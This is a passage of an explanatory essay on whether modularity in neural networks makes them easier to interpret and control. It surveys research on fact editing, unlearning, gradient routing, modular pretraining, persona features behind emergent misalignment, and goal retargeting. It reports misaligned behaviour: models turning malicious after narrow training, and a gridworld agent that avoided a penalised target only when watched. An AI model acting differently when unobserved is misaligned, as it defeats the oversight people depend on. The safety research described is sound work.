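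Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This doesn't show whether a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions. Changing what a model said about a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact. An analyst can therefore find a fact that is spread across many neurons, even if it has no module of its own.

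The most relevant result for Ruthenis's argument came from moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that the residual stream has a common format that an analyst could learn in one layer and use in others. But a common format does not make the interface between components narrow, because each component may still read the outputs of many others.

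*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) offers a better candidate for an interface. It reports a privileged set of representations that a model can report and use for flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Decoding this set would bring much of the benefit Ruthenis describes if specialised parts of the model exchange most of their results through it. If they also exchange many signals through the automatic processing, decoding the set would explain only what the model can put into words.

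A network can have clean neurons, each with one obvious meaning, without having modules, and vice versa. If each clean neuron depends on thousands of others across the whole network, an analyst could label every neuron and still have no group to study separately. Conversely, neurons $u$ and $v$ have no simple meaning of their own, but the solutions $a$ and $b$ behind them may be entirely separate. Clean neurons make labelling easier, and modules reduce the number of interactions left to explain.

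Readable neurons make it easier to look for modules. Researchers could choose a group of neurons that seem to share a job, write one short description of that job, and list the few outside signals that should affect the group. They could then test whether someone can predict the group's combined output on new text from only the description and the values of those signals. A random group of the same size would provide a baseline. If the short description worked nearly as well as separate descriptions of all the neurons, the group would be a module in the sense that matters to an analyst. Repeating the test on several unrelated tasks would show whether the description still holds when the model reuses the group.

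## Does modularity make a network easier to control?

People may want to remove a dangerous ability from a trained network, correct a fact it gets wrong, or change the goal it pursues. Training a new network could achieve any of these, but for a large model, changing only a few weights would take far less computation. Modules should make such changes safer, because a change inside a module can affect the rest of the network only through the module's interface, which an engineer can monitor.

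Reuse can make a network easier or harder to control. Suppose one part of a medical model produces an estimate, s, of how easily a virus spreads, and three tasks use it. One task orders 10s doses of vaccine and another reserves 3s hospital beds. The third, which the developers never wanted, gives the virus a score of 2s as a weapon. For a certain virus, s should be 5, but the part gives 4.

| Change to the network | Vaccine doses | Hospital beds | Weapon score |
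|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct the shared part | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| Correct the shared part, then delete it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the shared part, then set the third task's weight to zero | 50 | 15 | 0 |

A single correction fixes all three answers, including the one that helps an attacker. Deleting the part removes two useful abilities along with the unwanted one. Setting one weight to zero removes only the unwanted ability, but it leaves the estimate in the network. An attacker who can train the model can then recover the weight from one example. If the estimate is 5 and the score is 10, the missing weight is 2.

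If each task had its own copy of the part, the developers could delete the third copy and keep the others, but an attacker could still connect the weapon score to one of those. So however modular a network is, an ability is hard to remove permanently if useful tasks need the same knowledge.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

The obvious way to correct a fact is to find where the network stores it and change it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could recall. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds random noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer recognises it. In one example, the noise reduced the model's probability of placing the Space Needle in Seattle from 0.92 to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original activity in a few layers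 at a time. If this brings back the right answer, those layers carry information about the fact.

The researchers then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and found that edits worked no better in the layers that tracing had picked out. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Much of the difference between layers may come from the last one, because edits to the other layers were on average more than 96 per cent successful. But in most layers, the tracing results for individual facts also had almost no correlation with success.

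An edit can work in the wrong place because it need not replace the stored fact. The edited layer may instead add a new answer that outweighs the old one. The old fact would then still be in the network, and a different question might retrieve it.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which parts of a language model to edit, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When these models name an athlete's sport, some MLP layers first look up the sport and add it to the residual stream, and later parts extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output tended to select the extraction stage, and editing the parts they selected often worked no better than updating the whole model. Edits restricted to the lookup layers had fewer side effects and were harder to undo. The old answers were less likely to reappear in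 multiple-choice questions, or after the researchers retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half.

Knowing what a part does may therefore be more useful than knowing that it affects the answer. But even locating a fact accurately does not guarantee a good edit. Researchers usually have to infer where a fact is stored, and as *LACUNA* (2026) points out, checking one method against another shows only whether the two agree. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding invented facts to chosen parameters. Its method of locating the facts scored 0.981, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the storage location was the better place to intervene for 17 of 36 facts, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, was the better choice for 35 of the 36.

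Restricting an edit to relevant layers can still reduce side effects. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), researchers trained AI agents on people's corrections of their mistakes. In one model, training only eight layers reduced the need for human intervention to 0.225 on the study's scale, while training all the layers reduced it to 0.205. Training eight layers changed 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million and did less damage to the agent's habit of asking legitimate clarifying questions. Results in other model families were mixed.

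More precise edits are possible, but they do not yet work better. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece of their decomposed language model by hand to make the model favour the letter "o" in emoticons. The edit worked, but it also affected other predictions and did worse than LoRA. At a coarser scale, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating a few attention heads can remove some abilities. Li and Subramani warn that edits to whole weight matrices may affect unrelated behaviour, because the component-level circuits they found were not specific to one task.

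These studies vary where the edit is made, but the argument for modules is about what kind of network is edited. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests this more directly by using the same data and the same three algorithms for removing knowledge, and varying only the model. With all three algorithms, models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately had a better trade-off between forgetting the unwanted knowledge and keeping the wanted knowledge. Separate representations need not be modules, but this is the result we would expect if the argument for modules were correct.

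### Choosing where a network stores knowledge

If developers decide before training where a network will store knowledge, they do not have to search for it later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this by controlling which weights learn from which data.

In ordinary training, gradient descent works backwards from the error, L. For each neuron v, it adds up v's effects on the error through every later neuron u that receives its signal. Gradient routing multiplies each term in this sum by a number, α, that the developer chooses separately for each example:

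$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

The tildes mark slopes that include these multipliers. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If a connection's α is 0, no learning signal passes back along it. The multipliers affect only learning, so they do not change the network's predictions.

To make an ability removable, Cloud and colleagues used three steps.

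1. Add new neurons to some of the network's layers.
2. Train the network from scratch. On chosen words in the unwanted data, let the new neurons learn normally, but reduce or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on the wanted data to repair the damage.

The researchers first tried gradient routing on a small model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands as unwanted. They compared it with filtering, the usual standard, which means training a new model without the unwanted data. When every unwanted story was labelled, filtering was the hardest to undo. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted ability than filtering. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of data routed to the new neurons.

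Cloud and colleagues propose that routing copes with missing labels because of an effect they call absorption. Once the new neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also become active in unlabelled stories about forests. They help predict those stories, which leaves less error for the original neurons to learn from. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one number in the residual stream. That number also became associated with related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon".

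A larger test shows how much the rest of a network can come to depend on the removable part. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. After deleting those neurons, they repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary web text. They then tried to restore the lost ability by training the model on two virology passages.

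| Test text | Extra error after deletion | Extra error after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Virology, ignoring the 20 routed words | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Deleting the neurons hurt performance on ordinary text even more than on virology. The neurons had been active on all text during training, so the rest of the network had learned to rely on them. After the repair, the remaining damage was mostly confined to virology.

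### Later versions of gradient routing

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this dependence by switching the removable part off for some of the wanted data during training, which trained the network to work without it. Data labelled as unwanted could update only the removable part, while unlabelled data could update everything. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, aiming to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, the removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons.

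For the same performance on other subjects, this method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, even when the filter also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. However, it needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same performance on general subjects. On the subjects closest to biology, the model did worse than one trained without biology articles, but better than one trained without any of the four subjects. Some loss on those subjects is expected, because biology articles also teach a model about medicine and chemistry.

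The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed 350 steps of further training on biology to match an unfiltered model, as many as the strictly filtered model needed. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning method needed only 50. In the virus example, the removal corresponds to deleting the shared estimate, and unlearning corresponds to deleting one weight that uses it.

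Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules in one model. They added four small modules to every MLP block, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The original network, called the core, was active for all text. Text on one of the four subjects also activated that subject's module. This text always updated the module but updated the core only half the time. On general text, they sometimes activated a randomly chosen module too, so that the core would work with or without it.

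Developers could then give a virologist the virology module and withhold the other three. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. In a model with 800 million parameters, performance on both the kept and the removed subjects was close to that of separately filtered models. Switching on several modules at once did not noticeably harm any of them, even though the researchers had never trained all four together.

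Roland and colleagues measured performance by how much training an ordinary model would need to reach the same error. When only half the training data had labels, their model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60 per cent of its training. With filtering, the model did as well as an ordinary one after 85 per cent. Some of the ability that remained at 60 per cent is general skill with language, which helps with text on any subject. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind that of ordinary models.

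The design combines modules with reuse, because every subject uses the same core. An earlier method, DEMix, gave each subject its own module, with no shared core. Roland and colleagues found that it performed poorly when some subjects had much less data than others, because each module had to learn the basics of language again from its own data.

Sharing a core also limits what developers can remove. If making a vaccine and making a weapon require the same biology, and the core learns that biology from general text, deleting a module will not remove that knowledge. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate wanted and unwanted abilities that overlap substantially. They also tested whether removed abilities could be recovered with only about half a million tokens of training per subject, and they expect that an attacker with much more data could partly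 restore an ability even in a filtered model.

These are the clearest cases in which modules make a language model easier to control. In all of them, developers chose the module boundaries and labelled at least some of the data. EMO needed no such labels, but its users choose which experts to keep rather than removing a specific ability.

### One direction that affects many behaviours

Reuse can also spread a change that nobody intended. If developers train a language model to write insecure code, it may start giving malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had a similar effect.

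The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the harmful training. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o's activity caused malicious answers to many kinds of question. Subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity made such answers less common.

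In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature caused misalignment in up to 62 per cent of answers, and suppressing one brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

The shared direction also makes the problem easier to fix. Wang and colleagues took a model that gave malicious answers after being trained on insecure code, and almost eliminated those answers by retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. The broad change in character was therefore partly separate from the habit of writing insecure code.

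These experiments are good evidence of reuse, since the same direction influences answers on many subjects. They do not test modularity, because the researchers did not isolate the neurons that produce the direction or check whether those neurons affect the rest of the model through only a few signals. Also, no single feature controls all bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature related to sarcasm increased errors.

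Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to separate the broad change from the narrow lesson. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. The differences in the model's activity yielded a small set of directions shared across four unrelated subject areas. Blocking these directions during training on harmful data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect.

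But blocking the shared directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it did not isolate the broad change. That does not matter if the narrow behaviour is harmful. Editing the weights after training did not work either. In the clearest case, the tendency returned within the same set of directions that the edit had cleared. These results come from a single model, but they are a reason not to assume that targeting a shared signal makes precise changes easy.

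### Could an agent's goal sit in a separate part?

The most ambitious kind of control would be to read an agent's goal and replace it, leaving its knowledge and skills intact. The AI Safety Camp team that tried to replicate Kashtan and Alon's experiment hoped that a theory of modularity would show how to train agents whose goals are separate modules. John Wentworth calls a related proposal retargeting the search. If a network contains a general process that searches for ways to reach a goal, people could find that process and point it at the network's representation of what they want.

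Storing a goal separately can be useful when the goal might change. Suppose an agent on a five-by-five grid has to reach the top right corner. It could store one move, up or right, for each of the other 24 squares. If the target then moved to the bottom left corner, the stored moves for the 23 squares other than these two corners would be wrong. To handle every possible target, the agent would need 25 × 24 = 600 stored moves. An agent that stored the target as two coordinates, and worked out its moves from them, would need to change only those two numbers.

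An agent that faces many goals therefore has a reason to reuse one planner, and a reusable planner needs a signal that specifies the current goal. This argument resembles the one from modularly varying goals, in which the world stays the same and only the target changes. It also fits the recurrent networks of Driscoll and colleagues, which learned a new task when the researchers trained only the connections from a new task signal. People also seem able to pursue a new goal without relearning how the world works.

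But this argument applies only to goals that change. An agent may need to pursue a different subgoal every few minutes while its training always rewards the same final outcome. It then has reason to keep the current subgoal separate, but much less reason to represent the final goal at all. The final goal may exist only as a tendency to choose certain subgoals, just as the 24 stored moves lead to a corner that isn't itself stored.

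Even a separate goal might be hard to replace. The two coordinates have meaning only relative to the agent's map, so a person must learn how the agent represents places before changing them. For a goal such as "do what the user wants", that means finding a representation of the user's wishes that the planner can use and that stays accurate in unfamiliar situations. The planner may also contain shortcuts that work only for its usual goals, in which case it might pursue a new goal badly or keep pursuing the old one in some situations.

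There is little direct evidence either way. The persona features affect how a model behaves on many subjects, but nobody has shown that they set a target for a planner. A convincing experiment would be to take the suspected goal signal from an agent pursuing one goal and insert it into an agent pursuing another. If the second agent then pursued the first agent's goal competently in new situations, while still answering questions about the world as it did before, its goal would be separate in the required sense.

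Cloud and colleagues built something similar on purpose. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with two destinations, a diamond and a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to go only to the diamond. They could see which one it had reached in only some of the trials. The agent had two experts, one for each destination, and a third component that set how much influence each expert had. When the researchers could see which destination the agent had reached, only the expert for that destination learned from the trial. In all other trials, the whole network learned normally.

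After training, the researchers steered the agent towards the diamond using only the diamond expert. This worked better than their practical alternatives even when they observed only 1 per cent of the squares. When they instead penalised an agent for the ghost visits they observed, it learned to avoid the ghost when they could see it and to go to a nearby ghost when they could not.

The experiment shows that developers can train an agent with a removable tendency to seek one thing. But the researchers imposed the separation by supplying the two experts and the rule for training them. Each expert also received the whole state of the grid and could learn its own way of getting around, so removing the ghost expert may remove a complete set of habits rather than a target that a shared planner could exchange for another.
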